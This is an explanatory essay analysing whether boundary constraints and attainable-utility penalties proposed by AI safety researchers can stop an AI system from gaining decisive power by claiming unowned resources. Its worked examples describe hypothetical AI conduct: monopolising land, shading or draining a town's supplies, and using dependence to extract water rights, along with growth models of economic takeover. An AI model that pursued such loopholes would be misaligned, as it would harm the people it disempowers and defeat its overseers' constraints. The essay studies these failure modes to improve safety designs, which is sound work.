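# Unclaimed Resources and Power Accumulation by AI Systems That Respect Boundaries

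## What are boundary constraints and attainable-utility penalties?

Boundary constraints and attainable-utility penalties are two kinds of rule that AI safety researchers have proposed to keep a capable AI system from doing serious harm. A boundary constraint forbids the system from crossing other people's boundaries, such as their skin, fences or borders, without consent. An attainable-utility penalty lowers the system's score when it changes how well it could achieve various goals. Researchers proposed both mainly because nobody knows how to write human values down for a machine, and either rule could provide some safety without that step.

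The two rules differ on taking things no one owns. A system can take unclaimed land, sunlight or a new market without touching anyone's body or property. If it takes enough, it may gain decisive power, meaning enough control over resources to settle outcomes that matter to others whether or not they agree.

Consider an AI system that runs a power company and is assigned the goal of generating electricity. The company has 10 units of solar capacity, and a nearby town has another 10. Next to them is an empty plain that no one owns, with room for 90 more units. The system has four options.

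| What the system does | Company's units | Town's units | Room left on the plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with what it has | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Claims the plain and builds on it | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Takes the town's panels | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| Wrecks the town's panels | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Most people would expect any sensible safety rule to prevent stealing or wrecking the panels. Claiming the plain is harder to classify, because the town keeps all its panels but the company ends up with 100 of the 110 units that the area can hold.

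### Boundaries

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. A person, a company and an AI system can all be agents. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, an essay by an AI researcher for other researchers, uses the somewhat wider class of "living systems", which includes a country whose government is too divided to act like an agent. He defines a boundary as whatever "physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment". His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network and a national border. He insists that a boundary is more than a social norm. For example, the norm that an employee asks before hugging the boss protects a separation between their bodies that exists regardless of the norm.

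Critch approached boundaries through a gap in bargaining theory. The standard mathematical solutions to a bargaining problem measure each side's gain from a fixed fallback, the outcome that side gets if the talks collapse. In practice, the fallback can change during the talks. A person who makes an ugly threat in a business negotiation may be arrested, whereas after an ordinary failure to agree, everyone would have gone home. Something has to protect the fallback from the dispute, and for many people that is a home where others leave them alone. Critch proposed that boundaries in general provide this protection. Jan Kulveit, commenting under the essay, objected that biologists and the neuroscientist Karl Friston had understood the importance of boundaries for years. Critch agreed, but maintained the narrower claim that economists and game theorists had not absorbed the point.

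Critch's follow-up essay, *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), restates the idea in terms of probability, using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest, so that anyone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a beginner's guide to Critch's essay, models a human and an environment as two chains, each influencing its own next state, with a boundary between them. Critch divides the boundary into two parts. The environment acts on the system through the passive part (perception), and the system acts on the environment through the active part (action). With a perfect boundary, no other influence crosses. Real boundaries leak, so Critch requires only approximate separation and measures the leak as an amount of information.

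Crossing a boundary doesn't violate it if the party inside consents. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Neither violates the other's boundary, because each organism's own decision process opened its membrane. Likewise, if the town sells its panels to the company, the company hasn't violated the town's boundary.

David Dalrymple, who writes under the name davidad, turned the concept into a proposal for AI. In an August 2022 post, reproduced in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), he described a "night watchman", a single very powerful AI system that guarantees its citizens a baseline of security and does nothing else. That December, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he stated the hope behind it as the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). The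 hypothesis is that there is some set of features of the world's course that humans can understand and can feasibly keep near zero, and that doing so makes it very probable that humanity survives. Dalrymple gave progress on boundaries by Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant as his main reason for optimism. One could hope to count boundary violations and hold them at zero. He has since marked the essay as largely outdated by its successor programme, Safeguarded AI.

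### Reward, attainable utility and power

The penalty originated separately, in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) by Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) recast it in the standard terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

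Reward is a number that the designers attach to each combination of situation and action. The agent tries to gather as much of it as it can over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, is worth 10 in total. Turner and colleagues set γ to 0.996 by default, which makes the agent much more far-sighted, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about two thirds of its weight.

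The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose a robot with a nearly flat battery earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends sweeping. If it sweeps now, it earns 1 and then its battery dies, so the Q-value of sweeping is 1. If it goes to the charger, it earns nothing at this step and 1 at every later step, assuming the charge lasts forever. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, charging has the higher Q-value, 9.

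The robot's attainable utility for a goal is how well it could achieve that goal from its present position if it acted optimally. This applies even to goals the robot does not have, such as delivering parcels or guarding a door. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner compares utility to the dollars a person has, and attainable utility to the additional dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally.

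In the literature on attainable utility, power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Charging the battery increases the robot's power because it improves the robot's prospects at sweeping, delivering and guarding. On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested to Turner that maximizing power in the real world would amount to piling up generally useful resources, and Turner agreed. This definition doesn't refer to other people, so a castaway with an island full of timber and fresh water has a good deal of power, though no decisive power over anyone.

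Turner arrived at this measure after he came to think that earlier attempts to limit an AI system's impact, which penalized its "effects on the world", faced a dilemma. If the penalty covers whatever happens in the world, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things, but if it leaves out what other people do, the agent has a reason to get them to cause the effects it would be penalized for. He decided to measure how an action changes the range of things the agent could achieve. Making one paperclip hardly alters that range, while turning the planet into paperclips destroys most of it, because the energy and matter are then no longer available for anything else. Deriving a powerful, widely applicable algorithm expands it. Turner's penalty counts both losses and gains as impact, compared with the outcome of doing nothing (the inaction baseline). The tendencies he hoped to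 neutralize included acquiring resources.

Attainable-utility penalties track the agent's own abilities. Filan objected to Turner that when a robot breaks a vase, the problem is surely that the owner can no longer put it on the table, and the robot's loss of vase-related options seems irrelevant. Turner answered that it is hard to say what a human's available actions even are, whereas the designers know the robot's. He also argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, then its abilities limit how badly things can go for them. He acknowledged that a robot's abilities can differ from a human's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. The agent's abilities are a convenient proxy for people's, but the proxy deserves some suspicion in the case of the solar plain, because the town's ability to light its houses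 is different from the company's ability to generate electricity.

### A prohibition and a price

Constraints and penalties work differently even when they are meant to address the same harm. A constraint rules out certain actions before the agent chooses, however much reward they would bring, and does not discourage the remaining ones. A penalty leaves every action available but subtracts from the agent's reward, so the agent will still take a penalized action if it gains enough by doing so.

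A constraint does nothing to discourage a harmful act that falls just outside its definition. One reason Turner and colleagues gave for not relying on constraints is that designers may be unable to specify all the relevant ones. A penalty fails if it is too small. Designers set its size with a single multiplier, and Turner worried on AXRP about who would control it. Competing companies would each have a reason to let their systems have slightly more impact than the last, and only one would need to go too far. He also said he was less excited than before about using the method to make very advanced AI safe, although he still saw practical uses, such as robots that do not break things. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the method by adjusting the multiplier while the system runs, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

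Dalrymple's own proposals include more than boundary constraints. The night watchman, as he described it in 2022, scores the world by its worst-off citizen, and the score falls with the extent of boundary violations and with any shortfall in that citizen's baseline access to natural resources. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which he published in August 2023, requires plans that verifiably avoid violating the natural boundaries of humans. It also proposes a penalty on departures from the course the world would have taken had no powerful AI system acted, because he expected that the easiest plan to find might involve too much power-seeking. A bare prohibition on crossing boundaries is therefore a simplification of what he wanted, but it is worth studying by itself because it isolates how much of the protection comes from the boundaries.

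### Safety without a full account of human values

The first problem on Dalrymple's 2023 list is that value "is fragile and hard to specify". An AI system that optimizes hard for a slightly wrong description of what people want may produce something nobody wants. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) borrows his list and counts 24 research agendas that address this problem.

Dalrymple proposed that the first very powerful systems need not understand everything humans care about, only a minimum that keeps people safe and gives time to work out the rest. The "MVP" in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* stands for "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the smallest version of a thing that works. *Safety first*, an essay on the same hypothesis, argues that safety requires only that actively harmful outcomes do not occur, which is hopefully easier than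 full alignment with human values. Boundaries seemed a good candidate for the minimum because an outsider can often detect them. Whether a wall stands, or whether information passes through a firewall, does not depend on anyone's tastes in the way that what counts as a good life does.

Protecting only boundaries leaves out a great deal. Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin use cancer as an example in their summary of Dalrymple's plan. A system that only protects boundaries could defend people against violence and pandemics, but it probably would not stop them from dying of cancer, because cancer occurs inside the boundary.

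Turner and colleagues arrived at a similar idea by treating the design of an AI system as a repeated game. The designers supply a reward function, the agent acts on it, the designers correct the problems they notice, and the agent acts again. Mistakes are tolerable as long as correction can still help. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designers can send it to the right one. If it smashes expensive equipment on the way, correcting its reward will not bring the equipment back. But smashing the equipment also sets back many other goals that the equipment could have served. An agent that avoids such setbacks will probably stay able to pursue the correct goal, even if nobody has told it what that goal is. This argument depends on the ability to achieve one goal being correlated with the ability to achieve others. Turner said on AXRP that when he wrote the 2019 paper he had only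 intuitions about why this should be so (a dead agent can achieve nothing, and a faster one can achieve more of most things), and that he wrote a later paper on power to find out.

Both approaches still need some human judgment. Dalrymple granted that specifying the absence of a catastrophe is hard and will take a lot of effort. Someone must also decide which boundaries count, and the researchers' examples range from single cells to nation states. Turner granted that comparing each action with doing nothing gives the agent some information about what people want, because it assumes that an idle agent leaves the important options open. He expected the method to have a lot of trouble when the agent must quickly make irreversible choices and the right choice depends on what people really want.

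## Why does a boundary constraint permit taking what nobody owns?

The empty plain lies inside no one's boundary, so the power company's AI system can claim any amount of it, from one unit of space to all 90, without breaking a boundary constraint. Critch's mathematics makes this precise and reveals a less obvious gap in the constraint. The system could leave the town short of light or water without crossing the town's boundary.

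### How Critch measures a crossing

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* divides the state of the whole world at each moment into four parts, from the standpoint of one living system. For the town, they might be:

- V, the viscera, is the town's inside: its residents, its homes, the charge in its batteries and its plans.
- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the inside mainly controls, such as the town's switches and the orders it sends out.
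- P, the passive boundary, is the part that the environment mainly controls, such as the light falling on the town's panels and the water arriving at its intake pipe.
- E, the environment, is everything else, including the company and the plain.

Time moves in steps, and the next state of the world depends only on the present one. If V, A, P and E stand for the four parts now, and V′, A′, P′ and E′ for the same parts one step later, Critch's two measures for a single step are:

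Infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces an observer's uncertainty about X when the observer already knows Z. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Infiltration therefore measures how much knowing the outside world helps an observer predict the town's next inner state and next action, when the observer already knows everything about the town's inside, its actions and its perceptions. If infiltration is zero, the environment affects the town only through P. Exfiltration measures how much the town's inside affects the world other than through its actions, for example through mind-reading. Critch combines the figures for all the steps into one, such as their average or maximum.

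*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a violation of a person's boundary as infiltration, which happens when influence from outside reaches the inside directly. Light that enters the eyes and sends a signal to the brain is not a violation, because it takes the normal route.

Two examples show how the infiltration measure works. Suppose the town has one full battery, and every night there is an even chance that thieves drain it. The town can't perceive anything beforehand that reveals whether they will come. An observer who knows everything about the town can only guess whether the battery will be full in the morning, while one who also knows the thieves' plans can be certain, so infiltration is 1 bit. Now suppose there are no thieves, but the battery starts empty and charges only if light reaches the panels, and a crane on the plain blocks the light half the time. The battery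 is again empty half the time, but the light on the panels belongs to P, so an observer who knows P already knows whether the battery will charge. Learning where the crane stands adds nothing, so infiltration is 0 bits.

Critch links the measure to autonomy through what he calls a decision rule, which predicts the system's next inner state and action from V, A and P alone. Such a rule can describe the town perfectly only if infiltration is zero. So if the town's boundary is left intact, the town's own responses to what it perceives fully explain what happens inside it.

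Dalrymple gave a related definition in a discussion under Chris Lakin's essay *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. An action pierces a boundary if it makes a model of the world that includes the boundary predict worse than a similar model that lets influences pass straight through it. Dalrymple compares the result with what would have happened without the action, which matters because mutual information by itself only measures whether two things vary together. If the thieves came every night, an observer could predict an empty battery without any information from outside, and the infiltration would be zero. Critch's formula can detect such regular theft only if the possible histories it covers include some in which the thieves don't come.

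### The score for each action

Claiming the plain changes only E. The town's homes, batteries and decisions still follow from V, A and P, so infiltration is zero. The plain has no infiltration score of its own, because Critch defines boundaries for living systems, which have an inside and make decisions that keep them going, and an empty plain makes no decisions. If animals lived there, or if it lay within a country's borders, the answer could change. Dalrymple has said he mainly wants to protect the boundaries of humans, but to some degree also those of plants and animals, and maybe those of nations and institutions.

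Claiming empty land scores zero whether the company takes one unit, 90 units at once, or 90 units in separate claims of one unit each. Even if a designer made the constraint as strict as possible by forbidding any infiltration, the company could still take the whole plain.

The scores for taking and wrecking the town's panels depend on where the town's boundary runs.

| What the system does | If the panels lie outside the town's boundary | If the panels lie inside it |
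|---|---|---|
| Works with what it has | No violation | No violation |
| Claims the plain and builds on it | No violation | No violation |
| Takes the town's panels | No violation | Violation |
| Wrecks the town's panels | No violation | Violation |

If the town's boundary consists of its residents' skin and the walls of their homes, the panels standing in an open field are part of the environment. If the company takes them, the residents notice only that less current arrives through the cable, much as on a cloudy day. Theft counts as a violation only if the town's boundary also encloses its property.

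People who work on boundaries disagree about whether it does. Critch's examples include a fence around a yard, which is physical, and a national border, which is largely legal. One reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written dialogue between Lakin and Dalrymple, suggested that boundaries could formalize property rights, but noted that those rights vary widely with culture, local laws and customs. The reader considered this partly an advantage, because developers could build systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects. However, Critch expects people to agree on boundaries more easily than on other preferences because his definition uses only information and causation. Defining boundaries by property rights would sacrifice that advantage, because physical facts alone don't show who owns an unfenced solar panel, for example.

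Commenters on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* had a similar argument. One held that no clear objective line separates an agent from its environment, so people should draw the line wherever it best fits human values. Another replied that the line is not straightforwardly subjective. Both can be right about different cases. A person's skin separates inside from outside whatever anyone thinks, while the line between the town's panels and the company's exists mostly because both sides recognize it.

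Even if the panels belong within the town's boundary, their protection depends on which part of the boundary they occupy. The formula for infiltration leaves out the environment's effects on P, since P is where the environment is supposed to have effects. If the panels count as part of P because the sun drives them, then smashing them with a hammer counts as zero infiltration. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the same ideas, raised a related difficulty with Critch: some parts of a boundary seem to be controlled by both sides, or by neither. Critch proposed using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to assign each feature to whichever side controls it more. For a fixed panel, that side may well be the environment, which would place the panel in P and leave it unprotected.

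Dalrymple's version works better here. He counts an influence as a piercing if it pushes the boundary outside its normal "operating conditions", even when it comes through an ordinary channel. In his example, ordinary speech that distracts someone does not pierce a boundary, but a noise that causes damage does. By the same reasoning, a hammer blow to a panel would count and a passing cloud would not. The table's last column assumes some fix like this.

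### Losses that arrive through normal channels

After claiming the plain, the company might build tall structures that shade the town's panels, or pump water from the river to wash its own panels. Less light would then fall on the town's panels, or less water would reach its intake pipe. The town already receives both inputs, so these are changes in P and the calculation with the crane applies to them. The town could therefore lose all its electricity or water without any infiltration.

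A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* raised this kind of case, asking whether destroying all of a person's food sources without touching their body would pierce a boundary. Dalrymple answered "Almost surely not." This fits his definition, because an ordinary model of a person already predicts what happens when the food runs out, even though starvation eventually destroys the body and all its boundaries. He concluded that an AI safety programme would also need a handful of positive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere hospitable.

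He said even more firmly that withholding a cure from a dying person does not pierce a boundary, because failing to help is not an impact. By that reasoning, the company could hold the entire plain, refuse to sell the town any electricity and still respect the town's boundary.

One of Dalrymple's answers gives the town a little more protection. He thought that enclosing someone's house in concrete, with the person inside, would probably count as a piercing, because people can normally walk out to the nearby streets and a model of them includes that ability. The same reasoning would probably apply if the company fenced the plain in a way that trapped the residents. But he added that more concrete makes no difference to someone who is already effectively imprisoned. It seems to follow that a company could close one road after another and commit a violation only with the fence that blocks the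 last one. The town's ability to expand onto the plain some day is a much weaker candidate for this protection than a person's ability to leave the house, since many towns function normally with no room to expand.

Lakin then asked whether a virus violates a cell's boundary when it infects the cell. The cell generally lets the virus in, against its own interests, rather than having its membrane broken. If this is a violation, Lakin asked, why isn't the cell's uptake of nutrients one too? Lakin did not know how to distinguish the two cases without mentioning the cell's preferences, and avoiding preferences was one of the attractions of boundaries.

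Asked about free food, Dalrymple said that providing resources does not violate a boundary as long as the resources are within normal operating conditions and the recipient has the usual amount of control over whether to accept them. This suggests a test, which nutrients pass easily. The virus is a harder case because the cell has its usual control over its gates but still lets in something harmful.

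The cell also illustrates the town's problem if a neighbouring organism has already eaten all the sugar in the dish. The cell's membrane is intact and its gates work, but there is nothing to let in. The neighbour only fed, taking in sugar just as a healthy cell does. Testing whether a recipient can refuse a delivery does not help a recipient whose deliveries have stopped.

Critch's theory can describe this kind of loss. Alongside the decision rule, he defines a situation rule, which uses E, A and P to predict what the environment will do. A living system survives only if its environment also stays "sufficiently hospitable", which he connects to the idea that an organism has a niche. The town's water and light are part of its niche. A constraint on infiltration covers only the direct influence of the outside on the inside, so it doesn't require the environment to stay hospitable. A designer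 could add a second constraint for that, but would then have to decide how much light and water the town needs, instead of simply requiring that a leak be zero.

### Could a wider boundary close the gap?

Extending the town's boundary to cover its property would protect more of what it depends on, but not the things it doesn't own. In the discussion of the seven acts, one participant suggested that if boundaries included property rights, they could cover the destruction of someone's food. The commenter who had posed the question partly agreed, but pointed out that the food belonged to a farmer. Most people depend on many things they don't own. The town owns its panels and pipe, but it doesn't own the plain, and it may not own the river upstream or the sunlight above the plain.

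One could go further and include everything the town depends on or might need, but another commenter under the same essay concluded that no reasonably precise definition of a boundary could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. For any definition, the commenter suspected, it would be fairly easy either to list simple ways of destroying someone without crossing their boundary, or to show that the definition is unworkable because different people's boundaries constantly overlap. With enough overlap, everyone has to cross everyone else's boundary all the time, and some notion of implied consent has to determine which crossings are acceptable. Someone fairly replied that the commenter had asserted this without proving it.

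The prediction holds for the solar plain in one case. If the town's boundary includes the plain because the town may need it one day, the company's boundary includes it for the same reason. All 90 units then lie inside both boundaries, and neither side can build anything without the other's consent. That might be a good arrangement, but adopting it means deciding who should control unowned land, and facts about where one living system ends and another begins cannot settle that.

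### Are intact boundaries enough for safety?

Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis holds that humanity would very probably survive if a suitable set of features were kept near zero. Each feature is a number, zero or below, that describes the course of events over a finite period in an AI system's model of the world. Zero means that nothing has gone wrong. The hypothesis also holds that technology allowed by existing science could, with high probability, keep the features near zero.

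Dalrymple expects to find the right property in the wide gap between ensuring that nobody kills everyone and satisfying every principle that humanity would endorse after ideal reflection. Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin's summary of his plan gives the example of someone who knows nothing about music but can still protect people's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

Boundary violations fit this format well, since each person can have a score that starts at zero and falls as infiltration rises. But if boundary violations are the only features on the list, the promise of survival is doubtful. Claiming the plain does not refute that promise, because a town can survive without room to grow. Destroying the food supply comes much closer to refuting it, because everyone could starve while all the scores stayed at zero.

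In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple agreed with Lakin that protecting boundaries won't be sufficient for all of safety, and that people would probably also have to specify clean water, clean air and a manageably small set of other things. He ultimately wants boundaries to provide a formal way to forbid doing harm, disrespecting people's autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. The last of these might apply to a company that takes a whole plain without consulting its neighbours. When Lakin asked how it would work, Dalrymple suggested using boundaries to identify the humans in a model of the world and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, but he said he had not thought much about it.

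In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024) makes a broader case against relying on moral rules of this type, arguing that an AI system could faithfully follow a deontological theory and still endanger humanity. Deontological theories judge acts mainly by duties and permissions, not by the overall value of their results. They look like a natural source of rules for AI systems because many of them include strong duties not to harm.

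D'Alessandro's main example concerns having children. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Every new person will suffer as well as enjoy life, so a system that applied this principle strictly might conclude that people should not have children. It could try to persuade people without attacking anyone. Or, as D'Alessandro suggests in a footnote, it might permissibly acquire a large share of the resources that sustain civilization and refuse to sell them at affordable prices, so that having children becomes unattractive. Whether its rules allowed this would depend on how it understood harm and coercion.

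The conclusion about children does not apply to boundary constraints, because they contain no principle for weighing a new person's pains against their pleasures. The method in the footnote still applies, and an ordinary goal is enough to motivate it. A system whose only goal is to generate electricity has reason to acquire land, water and sunlight, and it may keep them for its own use instead of selling them.

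D'Alessandro also discusses libertarian deontology, the version closest to a boundary constraint. It centres on self-ownership and duties not to interfere with people without their consent. He thinks it may avoid some of the problems with having children, but he repeats an old worry about monopolists who take all of a scarce, vital resource. Many libertarians agree that property rights must give way in some such cases. He finds it unclear which of their principles would block a catastrophe while still protecting a robust right to self-ownership, and says more detailed analysis would help.

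Adding absolute prohibitions to fill the gaps is hard because almost every act carries some risk. If the rule forbids any act with any chance of serious harm, the system can do almost nothing, since even building a panel on the plain might injure a passer-by. If the rule allows risks below some threshold, the threshold is arbitrary, and the rule provides no basis for choosing the less harmful of two forbidden acts when the system has to take one. D'Alessandro notes that philosophers have worked on this problem for years without a widely accepted solution. The problem affects a ban on boundary violations as much as a ban on leaving people without water.

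The best defense of boundaries is that their advocates never offered them as a complete theory of safety. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* claims only that boundaries account for a good part of safety, and asks readers for examples of harm that doesn't involve piercing one. Dalrymple commented on *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* that it described his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency" well, and that it would be great if people could do better. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis involves a set of features, so clean water can be one of them, with a score that falls below zero whenever someone doesn't have enough.

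This reply answers the charge that boundary researchers overlooked starvation and thirst, but it makes safety depend on the rest of the list, which someone has to write before the system acts. How long the rules must work also matters. According to Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin, Dalrymple is optimistic about finding rules that keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution, but relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Decades would give a system ample time to occupy a plain, whereas a few weeks might not.

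The additions Dalrymple names also address only part of the problem. Clean air and water, like the baseline access to natural resources in his night-watchman proposal, set a minimum for the town without limiting how much the company can take. The company could deliver all the water the town needs and still control 100 of the area's 110 units of solar capacity.

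## When does taking unclaimed resources add up to decisive power?

A company with 100 of a plain's 110 units of solar capacity dominates only that plain. In *AI Neorealism* (2022), Dalrymple described how something similar could happen to the whole world. He listed several ways AI might cause a catastrophe that humanity could never recover from. One of them, the "economic squeeze", involves no violence. An AI system gradually acquires nearly all the means of production, such as land, machines and energy, through individually innocent transactions. People no longer decide how the world uses its resources and lose most of their influence over the future.

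Dalrymple thought the squeeze would most likely come from many AI systems interacting, but that a single agent might also cause it, especially if its designers had succeeded in aligning it to avoid using force against humans. A boundary constraint is an attempt at roughly that kind of alignment. A system under the constraint will still pursue its goal by whatever means the constraint leaves open. It can claim unowned resources without paying or finding a willing seller, as it would have to when buying, so these resources make the squeeze easier for as long as they last.

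### How a small share becomes a large one

Suppose an AI system starts with 1% of the world's resources and takes only unclaimed ones, increasing its holdings by 50% a year. Everyone else's holdings grow by 3% a year. If total holdings start at 100 units, the AI system's holdings and everyone else's grow as follows.

| Year | AI system's units | Everyone else's units | AI system's share |
|---|---|---|---|
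| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 6 | 11 | 118 | 9% |
| 12 | 130 | 141 | 48% |
| 18 | 1,478 | 169 | 90% |
| 24 | 16,834 | 201 | 99% |

No one's holdings fall in any year. After 18 years, everyone else has about 70% more than at the start, but their share of the total has dropped from 99% to 10%.

The calculation is easiest with the ratio of the AI system's holdings to everyone else's. If a is the AI system's starting share, g is its yearly growth rate and h is everyone else's, then after t years:

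Ratio = a / (1 − a) × ((1 + g) / (1 + h))^t

AI system's share = Ratio / (1 + Ratio)

The time it takes to reach a share s is therefore:

t = ln[ s(1 − a) / (a(1 − s)) ] / ln[ (1 + g) / (1 + h) ]

In the example, the ratio starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.5/1.03, or about 1.456, every year. The system holds half of everything after 12.2 years, when the ratio reaches 1, and 90% after 18.1 years, when the ratio reaches 9.

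The result depends mostly on the gap between the two growth rates.

| AI system's growth | Everyone else's growth | Years to reach half | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 7 | 10 |
| 50% | 3% | 12 | 18 |
| 20% | 3% | 30 | 44 |
| 10% | 3% | 70 | 103 |
| 50% | 30% | 32 | 47 |
| 50% | 50% | never | never |

The starting share matters much less. A system that starts with 0.1% of the world's resources instead of 1% needs only about six more years to reach half.

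These figures assume that there is always more to claim. By the time the AI system holds 90%, total holdings are about 17 times what they were at the start. If there is less than that to claim, the system's share has an upper limit. Let U be the amount of unclaimed resources divided by the amount already claimed. A system that starts with a share a and takes nothing from anyone can reach a share of at most (a + U) / (1 + U). Starting from 1%, it can reach half only if there is about as much unclaimed as claimed, and 90% only if there is about nine times as much. In both cases, it has to claim all of the unclaimed resources.

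In practice, other people claim things too. If total holdings can only double, the unclaimed supply in the example runs out after about 10 years, when the AI system has 33% of all holdings. If total holdings can grow tenfold, the supply runs out after about 17 years, when the system has 84%. If growth slows for everyone in the same proportion as the supply shrinks, the final shares are about the same but take longer to reach.

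So a system can gain a dominant share through claiming alone only if the unclaimed supply is large compared with what people already hold. The solar plain meets this condition, with 90 free units and 20 claimed ones, but the world's farmland probably doesn't. A market that doesn't exist yet might meet it, and so might outer space if the law on orbits and space materials lets anyone keep what they take there. When the unclaimed supply runs out, the system can keep buying, as in Dalrymple's squeeze.

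### Could anyone grow that fast?

Growth of 50% a year is far beyond what today's leading economies achieve. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments about whether AI could make economies grow about ten times as fast as they do now. The main argument in favour is that AI could replace human labour, and that investors can add AI workers in a way they cannot add people. The arguments against include tasks that are hard to automate and slow the rest, people's preference for things made by humans, and regulation. But even explosive growth changes no one's share if everyone takes part in it, and the squeeze requires one party to grow faster than the others for a long time.

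In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, a post for the research group Forethought, Davidson (2025) looks for a way a leading country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" without aggression or breaking international norms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match humans at any task.

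Two economies that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative sizes. After AGI, however, growth might accelerate for a while, and a head start would then give the leader a growing relative advantage. If a follower is on the same path as the leader but one year behind, the leader is always ahead by one year's growth. It is 10% larger when growth is 10% a year and twice as large when the economy doubles every year.

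In its summary of the post, Forethought says the leader could reach more than 99% of global output, but only if it tries hard to get there. Davidson also set aside the possibility that other countries would intervene with force. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that even a small nation could easily outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or maybe months, and if the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo. These conditions are demanding because the rest of the world would have to let the leader pull away. An AI-run company would face a further obstacle because its government could tax it or break it up.

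### How a large share becomes power

A large share of resources gives its owner decisive power only if it includes things that others need and can't easily get elsewhere. Someone who owned 90% of the world's sand, for example, could not make other people do much.

One way to gain power is to outbid people for such things, which crosses no one's boundary because every sale is voluntary. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials. Necessities could then become unaffordable for people even while the economy produced more overall. Suppose the world in the growth example has a fixed supply of 100 units of water, and everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on it. Each party then gets water in proportion to its wealth. At the start, the AI system gets 1 unit and everyone else together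 gets 99. After 18 years, the others are 70% richer but get only 10 units. They could spend a larger fraction of their wealth on water, but the AI system could raise its bids too.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks rich. The growth example alone produces only relative disempowerment, but this can become absolute if a necessity such as water is scarce.

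The main mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* is the replacement of human labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour. Businesses serve people who have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI systems do the work, people lose most of this income, and businesses have less reason to produce what people want. Governments might change similarly, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to satisfy its citizens. The argument is theoretical, and most of it would apply even if no AI system ever claimed anything unowned, but it explains how people could lose their influence while keeping all their property.

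Dependence can also give the company power over the town. Suppose the company sells electricity so cheaply that the town scraps its old panels and its electricians find other work. If the company then stops the supply, the town has no electricity. A boundary constraint would presumably allow this, just as it allows the company to refuse to sell in the first place. While a supply contract is in force, the constraint would arguably forbid stopping, because breaking the promise would take away something the town had relied on in its plans. Once the contract expires, however, the company can decline to renew it.

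The company may never need to cut the supply. It can offer to renew the contract in exchange for the town's water rights or its remaining land, and the town can refuse only by accepting a blackout. Because consent makes crossing a boundary acceptable, a constraint that recognizes any consent would treat the deal as legitimate. The company would then have used leverage it gained without crossing the town's boundary to take what the boundary protected.

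Being first in a new market can have a similar effect. If the company lays the first cables across the region, a rival has to match years of investment before it can win a customer. Meanwhile, the company can put its profits into the next expansion. It could also keep its best technology and sell only older versions, so that its customers benefit without catching up. The think tank RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that feedback loops make lasting. Better AI, wider use and reinvested profits reinforce one another, so the gap between leaders and followers widens.

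### Competition and diminishing returns

The growth example has only one fast-growing agent. If a hundred AI systems of equal size shared the same growth, each would hold 0.9% of the world's resources when together they held 90%. None would have decisive power alone, and people could play them off against one another, for example by buying electricity from whichever was cheapest.

But humanity's share would still have fallen to 10%, and competition might speed up the decline. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to those that hand more decisions to AI. Each system would also have a reason to claim open land before its rivals did. So competition protects people from a single dominant AI system much better than it protects their collective share.

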